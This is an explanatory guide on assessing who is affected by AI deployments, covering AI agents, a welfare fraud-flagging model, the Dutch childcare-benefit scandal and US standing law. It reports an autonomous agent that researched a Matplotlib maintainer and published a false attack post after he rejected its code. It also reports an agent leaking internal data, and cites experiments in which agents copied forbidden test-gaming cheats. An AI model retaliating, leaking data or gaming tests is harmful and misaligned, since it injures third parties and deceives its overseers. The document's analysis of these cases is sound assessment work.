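An AI agent that sends messages, buys things, posts or edits on somebody's behalf partly chooses whom to affect while it is running. That makes it harder to assess than a data centre, where assessors can count the neighbours before it opens because they live at fixed addresses.

Suppose a letting agency uses an agent to arrange repairs in the flats it manages. When a tenant reports a leak, the agent reads her email, messages three plumbers, books one of them, pays a deposit and tells the caretaker to turn off the building's water. The agency knows its tenants' names in advance, but not which plumbers will get the work or who will be visiting a friend upstairs while the water is off. An assessment made before use can list "plumbers within ten miles" and "other people in the building", but the agency can identify the individuals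 only later, if at all.

The agent may also acquire new abilities. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a journalist describes forwarding voice memos to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. The agent downloaded a transcription program from GitHub, installed it and transcribed the memos. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, expect agents to increasingly choose their own tools during a task. If that happens, a description of the agent written before launch can go out of date without anyone changing a setting.

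### Starting from tools and permissions

An agent's tools limit whom it can reach. Without a payment card, for example, it cannot overpay a plumber. The assessors therefore list every tool, account and permission, including permission to read, and ask whom the agent could reach with each one if nobody stepped in. They use this list alongside the five paths described earlier, which are still needed to find people such as the data centre's neighbours.

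| Tool or permission | Whom it can reach | What could happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agency's mailbox | Tenants and anyone they mention | The agent learns about debts, illness or a partner who is not on the lease |
| Send emails and texts | Tenants, plumbers and anyone whose address it can find | Wrong instructions, or private facts sent to the wrong person |
| Search the web | Anyone who has left a trace online | The agent judges a plumber by an old post or by somebody with the same name |
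| Spend up to £300 a job | Tradespeople, and landlords who pay the bills | Lost work for some, needless repairs for others |
| Arrange access and shut-offs | Everyone in the building | Hours without water |
| Post reviews | Anyone it writes about, and their customers | Public criticism that may be false |
| Install software | Depends on the software | Unknown |

Some permissions are riskier together. An agent can do limited damage with private emails if it can't publish anything, or with publishing rights if it has nothing private to reveal. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an OpenClaw agent on a public platform for analysing current events. The agent apparently also had access to internal material, and it published internal data. Web search and reviews are also risky together, because the agent could research a person and then attack him. The seven rows of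 the letting agency's table make 21 pairs, which somebody could check in an hour.

For each permission, the assessors also record whether a person approves the action first and whether that person has the time and a reason to refuse. Removing a permission is often easier than assessing it. An agent that arranges repairs doesn't need to post reviews, so the agency could switch off that permission and delete its row.

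### Correcting the list with activity logs

Once the agent is running, its activity log should record each action, the tool used, the recipient and the text. After the first week, someone at the agency compares the recipients with the types on the list. The agent may, for example, have been messaging a tenant's mother because she once reported a fault for him. The agency then adds "relatives of tenants" to the list and decides whether the agent should be writing to them.

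Reading a random sample of messages catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If one message in 20 goes to an unlisted type of person, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100 does, the chance falls to about 39%. A better method is to sort the log by recipient, look at everyone the agent has contacted for the first time, and read everything it has published.

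Logs mostly omit people the agent affects without contacting them. A plumber the agent never asks for a quote will not appear, so the agency also has to compare the plumbers it used before with those the agent uses now. Every message should include a way to reach a human at the agency, because a recipient may know about others who had to deal with the result.

### The attack on a software maintainer

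Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts, and his role includes deciding which proposed changes to accept. In February 2026 he rejected a change proposed by an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in any new contribution. Shambaugh had also reserved this task for people new to programming, and had taken longer to write it up than he would have needed to make the change himself.

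The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case the next day, quotes the end of the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of hypocrisy and speculated that he felt threatened. The agent had looked up his past contributions and personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology, preserved by Longterm Wiki, that begins, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer".

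#### How much the agent did by itself

The rejection, the comment and both posts were public, so there is little doubt that they exist. Whether anyone told the agent to attack is less certain. Shambaugh used GitHub records to reconstruct its activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a machine was doing the work, but a person could still have prompted the attack.

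The deployer came forward anonymously about a week later. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the deployer described a "social experiment" in which the agent would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The deployer had told it to blog often and manage its own reminders, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. A file describing the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right.

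Gizmodo had earlier found a fill-in-the-blanks template on the agent's blog and suspected that somebody had instructed it to write posts. The deployer's statement confirms that suspicion, but it doesn't follow that the agent was told to attack anyone. Nobody can check the statement, and the deployer has an obvious reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh, who is well informed but still guessing, puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the deployer directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was only pretending to be an AI. Who is to blame depends on which of these is true, but Shambaugh was harmed in any case.

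The harm also spread. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute containing quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted it. He was better prepared than most people would be, because he already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' files and could spend hours that day writing a reply. An assessor should therefore not judge how serious such an attack is by how well he coped.

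#### Which assessment would have listed him

The laws described earlier would probably not have required anyone to list Shambaugh as an affected party. Fixing bugs in a charting library is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, and a data protection assessment would have missed him because the deployer apparently had no plan to research maintainers. Deployers like this one are also unlikely to have anyone who does assessments. According to the United Nations University, OpenClaw made agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message.

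The voluntary methods from ISO/IEC and the Council of Europe do better because they also include people who can influence a system or activity. Maintainers decide what happens to the agent's code, so a careful assessor using either method would have listed them as a group. But the assessor would probably have described the effect on them as "more code to review", since Matplotlib was already struggling with a surge of poor AI-assisted contributions.

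Tracing the agent's tools would have come closest to identifying who would be affected. The agent could search the web, comment on GitHub and publish blog posts that nobody checked, so it could publicly criticise anyone it dealt with. The most likely targets were people who rejected its work. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the deployer had set up the blog on purpose and could have asked whom the agent would write about. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that wrote angry posts after volunteer editors banned it.

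The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists those allegedly harmed as Shambaugh, "supply-chain gatekeepers", open-source maintainers, Matplotlib users and GitHub users. It is unclear how Matplotlib's users were harmed, since the project never adopted the code. The list leaves out the beginners for whom Shambaugh had reserved the task, one of whom would have lost a chance to learn if he had accepted the agent's work.

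Shambaugh is also hard to place among the roles used so far. He knew he was dealing with an AI, which would make him a user, but the agent was working for someone else. With agents, it is more useful to list the people an agent works for separately from the people it deals with.

His investigation also shows that deployers need to keep the logs. He had no record of what the agent did outside GitHub. The deployer had switched between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything the agent did. Only the deployer could have kept a full log, and they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

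### What developers tell their models about other people

Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat people the models do not work for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term *principals* for those whose instructions Claude, its model, should act on: Anthropic itself, "operators" (who build services with Claude) and users. Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other people, other AI agents, documents and search results.

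Claude should keep caring about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, but should not represent their interests. If the letting agency's agent ran on Claude, it should be honest with a plumber about the size of the job and considerate about his working hours, but it could still bargain for a lower price. It should be courteous to the plumber's AI agent if that agent is courteous, and may treat it with suspicion if it acts with ill intent. If the plumber emails an instruction to pay at once, Claude should treat it as information about what he wants rather than as an order.

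These rules help the plumber more than the visitor upstairs, who is affected by the conversation's result but, unlike the plumber, takes no part in it. Other parts of the constitution deal with harm to third parties and society in general, but Claude can weigh the visitor's interests only if something in the emails suggests that turning off the water will affect more than one flat. The agency knows the building and can include this information in its instructions.

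OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, has a similar ranking. Its late-2025 versions give authority to OpenAI, developers and users, in that order, and by default give none to web pages, files or tool outputs. Under these versions, a model acting by itself should also stay within an agreed scope and avoid side effects that the people in charge would not have wanted. That rule would protect a maintainer from a model's hostile blog post only if the deployer would not have wanted the post, though a separate rule protects people's privacy.

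An assessor cannot exclude third parties from those affected just because a document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how a model should behave. On its website, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack through their websites, but the agent wrote one anyway, and nobody outside knows which model it was using. Its personality file prohibited being unpleasant and leaking private information, but allowed everything else.

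### How effects travel downstream

The letting agency's downstream agents include the plumber's scheduling software, and the landlord who pays the bill without seeing the flat.

Neumann and Singh use *cascade* to describe how effects build up as the parts of an AI system act on one another's outputs. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a mental health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply to match. The employee's mention of a moment of stress ends in a formal workplace report.

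Each part may have worked as its maker intended. The outside service might list employees as the people it affects, and the model's provider might list users, but both might overlook the manager who receives the report or the colleague who takes over the employee's work. Neumann and Singh argue that audits of a model alone miss such effects. Audits of the finished application may show that something went wrong without showing why. Their example is invented, and they did not measure how often cascades happen. Even so, an employer assessing its deployment can ask each supplier what it passes on and to whom, then combine the answers into one list.

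Experimental evidence suggests that AI agents also pick up bad habits from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, which their instructions forbade.

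Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network to cheat from the start. Among the other agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The network comparison has a weakness, because only the agents next to the planted cheater were given a cheating neighbour at random. Vaid's smaller experiments controlled what each agent saw. When the record of teammates' work contained one cheat marked as accepted, rather than none, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model,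 and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

A developer's rule against obeying other agents' instructions may not stop cheating from spreading between agents, since the agents were following an example rather than an order. Rejecting bad work did not reliably stop it either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. An assessor should therefore list everyone who can read an agent's output, even output a checker has rejected, as well as those who rely on it.

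Several letting agencies' AI agents might share a record of finished repairs, using software that accepts any job with a date in the "completed" box. If one agent enters the date of the plumber's quote, and the others start doing the same, even tenants of an agency whose agent recorded repairs correctly at first may wait weeks for repairs that their landlord thinks are finished. Vaid studied only programming, so nobody knows how readily this would happen with repairs, but the tenants could plausibly be harmed and belong on the list of affected parties.

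A warning about a mistake works better if it comes before the system accepts the mistake. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of the agents that saw both went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. The agencies should therefore give tenants a way to report an unfinished repair before it is accepted into the shared record, and should remove false entries rather than just mark them wrong.

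### Whether an AI agent can be an affected party

Vaid's agents changed their behaviour in response to other agents' cheating, so in one sense the cheating affected them. Agents like these can pass effects on to others. The letting agency should list another agency's AI agent, as it would a shared database, because an error may pass through it to a tenant. To be an affected party, an agent would also need interests of its own, and Vaid's results don't show whether any AI agent has them.

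Anthropic's constitution allows that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). It also accepts that some questions about AI sentience "may never be fully resolved" (ITPro, *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*). Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has banned sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, though not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or testing. The argument for such rules is that if a system might be able to suffer, precautions that take little effort are worth taking even if the odds are low.

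Others, including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, and Pope Leo XIV, have publicly denied that AI could be conscious (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). If they are right, an entry for the agent's welfare protects nobody and takes time that the assessors could spend on tenants.

How AI agents treat one another can matter to people even if the agents have no interests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether five models acted as if they cared about other models' welfare, and often found that they did. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress. The researchers could not tell whether concern caused this behaviour, and they call the question of models' own interests "uncertain and contested". They also warn that regard for each other's welfare could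 make misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, more likely to cooperate. An assessor can list this risk to people without taking a view on AI consciousness.

Article 27 covers only natural persons, so it does not require an entry for the agent's own interests. An assessor who thinks the agent's possible interests deserve an entry should keep it separate from the list of people, so that a thousand copies of an agent do not outnumber forty tenants. If the assessor omits the entry, the exclusion record should give the reason, because the omission rests on a disputed view about AI rather than on the assessment's findings.

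## Counting the affected and deciding where to stop

After listing the affected groups, the assessors need to know how many people each group contains and how badly the deployment could hurt them. They can then decide whom to examine closely and whom to leave out. Rough numbers are enough, as long as they show where the numbers come from.

Suppose a city's welfare office buys an AI model that flags households for fraud investigations. The city pays benefits to 40,000 households. The model flags 2,000 of them a year, and investigators find fraud in 30% of those.

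### From flags to people

Of the 2,000 flags, 600 are correct and 1,400 are wrong. If the average household has 2.4 members, the wrongly investigated households contain 3,360 people. Everyone in the household lives on the money, even though the decision subject may be only the person who signed the claim.

Fear of an investigation may lead other households to stop claiming benefits they are entitled to. If 1% of the 40,000 do, that adds 400 households, or 960 people, and brings the total to 4,320. This total is slightly too high if some of the 400 stopped claiming after a wrongful investigation, because it includes them twice.

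The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Total people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 40% to 20% | 3,840 to 4,800 |
| People per household | 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 3,600 to 5,040 |
| Households that stop claiming | 1% | 0% to 3% | 3,360 to 6,240 |

The total ranges from 2,400, with all three at their most favourable values, to 7,840, with all three at their worst. The deterrence rate affects the total most, and the office knows least about it. The office will learn within a few months how many flags are correct, and its own files give the size of each household. To estimate deterrence, it would have to compare its number of claims with a similar city's, or ask advice centres who has stopped coming. If the assessors have only a day to improve their numbers, they should use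 it to estimate deterrence.

The total leaves out the 1,440 people in the 600 households where investigators found fraud. A child in one of these households did nothing wrong but still has less to live on while the family repays. The assessors should give these people a separate row, because even if the office is right to recover the money, it can choose how fast to do so.

They should also count what happens without the model. Suppose caseworkers now pick 2,000 households a year themselves and are right about 15% of them. They wrongly investigate 1,700 households, and the model would reduce that number by 300. That is a good argument for buying it. But the 1,400 households wrongly investigated with the model still belong on the list, since many of them may be households that no caseworker would have picked.

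A yearly figure can also hide who bears the harm. Over five years the office would carry out 7,000 wrongful investigations. If these fall on households at random, about 6,500 households would be wrongly investigated at least once. If the model keeps flagging the same households because their circumstances don't change, as few as 1,400 could be affected, but each would be investigated five times, which could ruin some of them.

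### Cut-off rules and how they fail

The effects extend beyond the household. A family under investigation may pay its rent late or borrow from a relative, who then puts off a car repair. A cut-off rule determines where the list of affected people ends, but each of the usual rules has a different flaw.

A *probability floor* leaves out any group whose members each have less than a stated chance of harm, such as 1%. It is quick to apply, but it can exclude the worst harm a model can cause. Suppose the model's mistakes lead to two evictions a year among 40,000 recipient households. The chance of eviction is 1 in 20,000, so the floor excludes it. The result also depends on how the assessors define the group. Among the 1,400 wrongly investigated households, the chance is 1 in 700, which is still below the floor. If both evictions come from 100 households that were already behind on their rent,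 the chance in that group is 1 in 50, which is above it. An assessor who wants to leave eviction out can do so by defining the group broadly.

Ranking by *expected harm* avoids this problem. The assessors multiply the number of people by the chance of harm and the size of the loss, and drop whatever falls below a stated total. But this method lets many tiny losses outweigh a catastrophe for a few people. For example, the welfare office might ask every household to fill in an extra form for the model, which would cost each one €5 in time and bus fares.

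| Harm in one year | Households | Loss to each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra form | 40,000 | €5 | €200,000 |
| Wrongful investigation | 1,400 | €100 | €140,000 |
| Eviction | 2 | €30,000 | €60,000 |

On these figures the form is more than three times as important as the evictions, which few people would accept. The assessors could legitimately give an eviction a higher value if they published the value and their reason for it. But the ranking would then depend mostly on their judgement of how bad an eviction is, and the multiplication would add little.

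The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights measure the severity of a harm by its *scale* (how grave it is for each person), its *scope* (how many people suffer it), and whether anyone can undo it. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. An eviction is grave and hard to undo, especially for a child who has to change schools, so it comes first even though it happens to only two households. The form comes last because the loss it causes is trivial and the office can abolish it next week.

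The severity test has no formula for weighing scale against scope, so two sensible assessors could disagree about whether 1,400 frightened families matter more than two evictions. The test also determines only which harms to address first. Under the principles, companies should address the lesser harms too, so an assessor who uses severity to shorten the list needs a separate reason for leaving those harms out.

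All these rules work poorly for harm that builds up across several deployments. A household on benefits may also face automated decisions about housing, school places, debt collection and credit. Suppose ten such systems each have a 0.8% chance of wrongly harming the household in a given year. With a floor of 1%, none of the ten assessments would include that harm, but if the errors are independent, the household's chance of suffering at least one is nearly 8%. In practice, one mistake often leads to another, for instance when a wrongful demand for repayment becomes a debt and the debt lowers a credit score. Lowering the floor doesn't solve this, because a larger number of systems, each below the new floor, can still add up to the same risk.

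A better rule for the welfare office would include any group with a plausible route to grave or irreversible harm, however unlikely. For lesser harms, the office would leave out a group if it expects fewer than ten households a year to suffer them, after adding the harm that the city's other systems do to the same people. Ten is arbitrary, so the office should show which groups a threshold of five would add and a threshold of twenty would remove.

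### How the Dutch list grew

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. In each case, it dealt with the parent who had applied for childcare benefit. Compensation also started with that parent, and the government added other people over the following years. The table shows the position at the end of 2025, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

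| Group | When the scheme reached them | Number | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents who applied for the benefit | 31,325 had come forward by April 2021 | 69,577 came forward; 43,753 recognised as victims | At least €30,000 |
| Children | Cabinet set money aside in October 2021 | 122,715 known; 115,368 paid | Up to €10,000 |
| Former partners | Invitations from September 2023 | 8,434 applications; 5,261 paid | €10,000 |
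| Next of kin of parents who had died | January 2025 | 1,162 relatives of 541 parents | Depends on the case |

The children include foster children and the children of the parents' partners and former partners. More than 560 relatives of children who had died received the payment the child would have had. The current number of children is 29% higher than the figure of about 95,000 expected in 2021, although some of the increase may come from parents whom the government recognised by mistake.

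Parents went through a quick first check and then, in most cases, a full assessment. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to members of parliament, states that the full assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom the first check had missed. Children qualify through an adult, so a mistake about a parent could also affect whether the children qualified. There are about 2.8 known children per recognised parent, which suggests that roughly 40,000 children may have had to wait for the result of the full assessment.

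The government also made the opposite mistake, if the newspaper NRC's sources are right that at least 20,000 of the recognised parents were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and that help for the real victims was delayed as a result. That account relies on emails and memos that NRC saw. The two errors may overlap, since some of the 14,805 could be among the parents recognised wrongly, but a list can be too narrow and too wide at the same time.

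By the end of 2025 the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion, of which just over €1.7 billion was basic compensation for parents. The government has made €11.6 billion available in total. In NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, the minister responsible says she hopes to finish by the end of 2027. These totals don't show what it cost to include people late. Payments to the later groups, about €53 million for former partners and at most €1.15 billion for children, account for only part of the bill. Delay also created more work. Courts ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

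For the children, the delay may matter more than the money. The size of the payment depends on the child's age on 1 July 2023, and a child who was ten in 2012 was an adult by then. According to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), more than 2,000 children from the affected families went into care, a higher figure than the 1,600 reported earlier. The cabinet plans to apologise to them in January 2027 and will reassess a limited number of files, which may allow some children to go home. Under the severity test, these children should have been a high priority from the start.

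In November 2026 a court in The Hague considered whether the state owed damages to the children of one of these parents. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the state had accepted liability to the mother but argued that it owed the children nothing beyond the payment they had received under the child scheme. The court agreed that liability to the mother did not automatically extend to the children, because the rules the state had broken protect the applicant. It still found the state liable to them, because the government must weigh a child's interests in every decision that concerns the child and could have foreseen what its demands would do to this family.

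Those demands built up over eight years. The tax office also deducted what the mother supposedly owed from her other benefits, and the court described a snowball effect that left the family in serious financial need. An assessor who looked at each year's demand separately, and disregarded any below a minimum size, might never have listed the children as affected.

The ruling is narrow, since the court called the case exceptional and stressed that the state is not liable to every child in the scandal. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) describes it as an interim judgment, and the court has yet to decide how much damage the children suffered. Three members of parliament have since put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). But an impact assessment can help to meet the test of what the state could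 have foreseen. A row for "children who depend on the claimant's income" would have shown the problem before the first demand went out.

### The exclusion record

The exclusion record lets a reviewer tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. For each group they leave out, the assessors must write down a reason that someone else can check. Here are two entries the welfare office might write.

| | Private landlords | Relatives outside the household |
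|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | A family whose payments stop during an investigation pays its rent late | A wrongly investigated family borrows money from a relative |
| Estimated number a year | None while payments continue; up to 840 tenancies if they stop, because 60% of the 1,400 households rent privately | About 350 families borrow, because 3 of the 12 families interviewed had done so |
| Reason for exclusion | The office keeps paying until a member of staff has confirmed an overpayment | The loans were under €200, and the families repaid them within three months |
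| Excluded from | Consultation and testing | Consultation and testing; relatives can still complain |
| Look again if | The office stops any payment earlier than that | Investigations take more than eight weeks on average, or a relative complains |

Each entry also needs a date and the name of the person who decided. A reviewer could challenge both reasons for exclusion. The landlords' exclusion depends on a safeguard, so somebody has to check that staff follow it. The relatives' exclusion depends on only twelve interviews, so the true number of families who borrow could be between about 80 and 800. A reviewer might ask for thirty more interviews or accept the risk because the loans are small. An entry that said only "relatives: minimal impact" wouldn't give the reviewer enough information to choose.

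The row for what a group is excluded from is needed because readers often assume that a group left out of one process is left out of all of them. Leaving relatives out of the consultation saves the office some work, but the office has no reason to refuse their complaints as well.

### Speaking for scattered groups

The 1,400 wrongly investigated households live all over the city and have no association. Most don't know the others exist, so nobody can speak for them simply by turning up to a meeting.

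The office can reach the households it has cleared through its own files. If it invites a random sample of them, rather than those who complained loudest, it will also hear from people with ordinary experiences. A random sample of 29 households has about a 95% chance of including at least one from any given subgroup that makes up a tenth of the cleared households. The office should pay people for their time and have an outside organisation do the interviews, since a family that has just been investigated is unlikely to criticise the investigators to their faces.

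Households that stopped claiming are harder to find. The Dutch government had a similar problem with young people in debt, who seldom ask for help. The tax authority, the redress agency and local councils shared data once to identify young people who had fallen behind on payments, and the councils then contacted them. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the association of Dutch municipalities surveyed 150 councils and found that they had reached an average of 56% of the young people they did not already know about. That is a good result for such a group, but officials had to look through people's debts without being asked. A welfare office that has just frightened people away from claiming should think carefully before doing the same. Food banks and advice centres could instead pass on an invitation without giving the office any names.

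Agencies can also find affected people by letting them apply without an invitation. The Dutch agency invited the former partners it knew of, and 5,995 applied. From December 2024, it gave those without an invitation six months to apply. At least 2,439 of the 8,434 applications came from people who had not been invited, though some of them may not have qualified.

Once the office has found some members of a group, it still has to decide whether they can speak for the rest. Leslie and colleagues warn that members of a community rarely share the same interests and experiences, and often hold unequal power. A pensioner and a lone parent may both have been wrongly investigated, but the lone parent may care most about keeping the school from finding out. A panel of six or eight people who disagree is therefore more useful than one articulate spokesperson. The Dutch redress operation has a youth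 panel separate from its parents' committee, and the panel helped write an action plan on work, education and recognition.

Relatives can represent affected people poorly even when they mean well. In the Netherlands, compensation for a family's additional losses goes to the parent on behalf of everyone in it. If a daughter took out a student loan because her parents had lost income, the parent receives the compensation for that income and decides whether to use it to pay off her loan. The government reminds parents that they can do so, but it would be safer to ask the daughter what she lost.

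Statistics can mislead in the same way when they stand in for something the office hasn't measured:

- *Complaints.* If one in ten wrongly investigated households complains, a count of complaints shows 140 households instead of 1,400.
- *Neighbourhoods.* Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 40% of the households in one district, and the model wrongly flags 7% of them but only 2% of their neighbours. The district's average is 4%, hardly different from the city's 3.5%, so a map of wrongful flags would show nothing unusual.
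- *Findings of fraud.* The calculation at the start of this section treats a flag as correct if the investigators found fraud, but investigators make mistakes too, as the Dutch parents discovered. If they are wrong about a fifth of the 600 households, another 120 households, with 288 people, have suffered a wrongful accusation as well as an investigation.

The last of these is the most dangerous because it hides the people the model has hurt most, whom the office records as successes. A second team could reassess a random sample of the fraud findings without seeing the first team's conclusions.

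### Reopening the list

A list describes the deployment as it was on the day the assessors finished the list. They should therefore write down which events will reopen the list and who is responsible for noticing those events.

A new use is the clearest case. If the office starts applying the model to disability benefits, carers may lose income and should join the list. New users can have the same effect without any change to the model. If the city's debt collectors gain access to the flags, someone whom the investigators would have cleared within a month may get a visit from a debt collector first. If a neighbouring city buys the model, that is a separate deployment and needs its own list, because its households may be larger or more likely to rent.

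Model updates are easier to overlook because the staff and the screen stay the same. Suppose an update raises the number of flags from 2,000 to 3,000 and lowers the share that are correct from 30% to 25%. The provider can truthfully advertise that the model now catches 750 cases of fraud instead of 600, but the number of people in wrongly investigated households rises from 3,360 to 5,400. The office should repeat the calculation before installing any update that changes the number of flags or the share that are correct. Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who may benefit in unintended ways. A provider that earns a fee for each flag would benefit from this update whether or not it helps the city.

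Whether a complaint reopens the list should depend on who sent it. Ten complaints from claimants about slow investigations concern people already on the list, and the office can handle them in the usual way. One complaint from a landlord is enough to send the assessors back to the exclusion record, because it suggests that their reason for excluding landlords no longer holds. A fall in claims should also count as a warning, since people who have stopped claiming are unlikely to complain. The office could set the trigger at a fall of 1% more than in similar cities, the deterrence rate it assumed.

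Some changes, such as a gradual rise in the number of three-generation households, happen too slowly to set off any of these triggers. A fixed annual review would catch them.

When a group joins the list late, the office also has to check its files for members of that group who may already have been harmed. If it discovers in the third year that the model often confuses fathers and sons with the same name, correcting the model protects only people the model has not yet flagged. The sons flagged in the first two years may still be repaying money they never owed.

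## Checking the list against rules on who may complain or sue

The sons whom the welfare office's model confused with their fathers have lost money, so a court could order the office to pay them back. Many other people on an assessor's list could not bring a case. Standing depends on how directly something harms a person and on whether a court can remedy the harm, and the requirements are much stricter in some legal systems than in others. Assessors who compare a finished list with these rules may find that they left out somebody who could sue. They can also see which groups can complain only to the deployer.

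### The American test

The US constitution lets federal courts decide only genuine disputes in which the person suing has something at stake. The US Supreme Court set out the standard test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The person suing must have an *injury in fact*, meaning a concrete harm that affects her personally and has happened or is about to happen. The injury must be traceable to the defendant and not to the independent choice of somebody outside the case. A ruling in her favour must also be likely to remedy the injury.

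The case concerned a new rule that American agencies no longer had to consult the government before funding projects abroad that might endanger a species. Conservation groups sued on behalf of members who had visited two of the places in question. Joyce Kelly had been to the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, and Amy Skilbred to that of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Both wanted to return, but Skilbred could not say when, because of the civil war. The Court held that intending to return "some day" does not make an injury imminent. It also refused to let everyone who works with a species sue over harm to it anywhere in the world, since an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo could then sue over an aid project in Sri Lanka.

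Four of the nine justices also found a problem with the remedy. The American aid agency had paid less than 10% of the cost of the Sri Lankan project, so nobody knew whether withdrawing the money would have saved any elephants.

The Court added that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for people who are not themselves the object of a government action, since their injury usually depends on how somebody else responds to it. Most third parties are in that position, but the Court was more generous to people who live beside a site. A neighbour of a planned dam can sue an agency for failing to write an environmental impact statement, without proving that the statement would have changed the agency's mind, but someone at the other end of the country cannot. So if the law requires an assessment and the deployer skips it, the people living closest may be the only ones who can object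 in court.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services*, a decision from 2000 whose main parts Gillman, Graber and Whittington reprint, reached the opposite result. A hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina had repeatedly discharged more pollution into the North Tyger River than its permit allowed, and people nearby stopped using the river because the pollution worried them. The trial judge found no proof that the discharges had harmed the environment, but the Supreme Court held by seven to two that the residents had standing. They had to show an injury to themselves, not to the river, and staying away was reasonable while the company was breaking its permit.

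Justice Scalia, who had written the Court's opinion in *Lujan*, objected that this made the injury requirement "a sham", because almost anyone living near an offending plant could meet it. He was right that the decision relaxed the requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* predicted that citizens would find it easier to bring environmental suits. But the residents had a much better claim than Kelly and Skilbred, because the pollution had already changed what they did at weekends.

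Under the decision, an association can also sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members do not each have to take part. The NAACP, which is suing xAI over the gas turbines in Southaven, can use this rule if some of its members live close enough to hear the turbines or worry about the exhaust. Citizens can ask for fines, which go to the government, because fines discourage further pollution. They cannot ask for fines if the violations had stopped before they sued.

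In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the US Supreme Court (2007) relaxed the test for standing for a state. The EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts owned a lot of the coast that rising seas would flood, and the Court accepted this as an actual and imminent risk. American transport produced only about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, so new rules for cars could not have saved the coast alone, but the majority held that a remedy may reduce a risk without removing it. The Court said Massachusetts had a special position because it was a sovereign state and Congress had given it a right to challenge the agency. Because Massachusetts had standing, the other challengers did not need it.

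A private person with the same complaint about the climate might well have lost. States may therefore be better placed than households to sue over harm spread thinly across many people. If distant data centres slightly increase illness in a West Virginia county, no family there can prove that the centres caused its child's asthma, but the state can cite the effect on thousands of residents.

### Europe's "public concerned"

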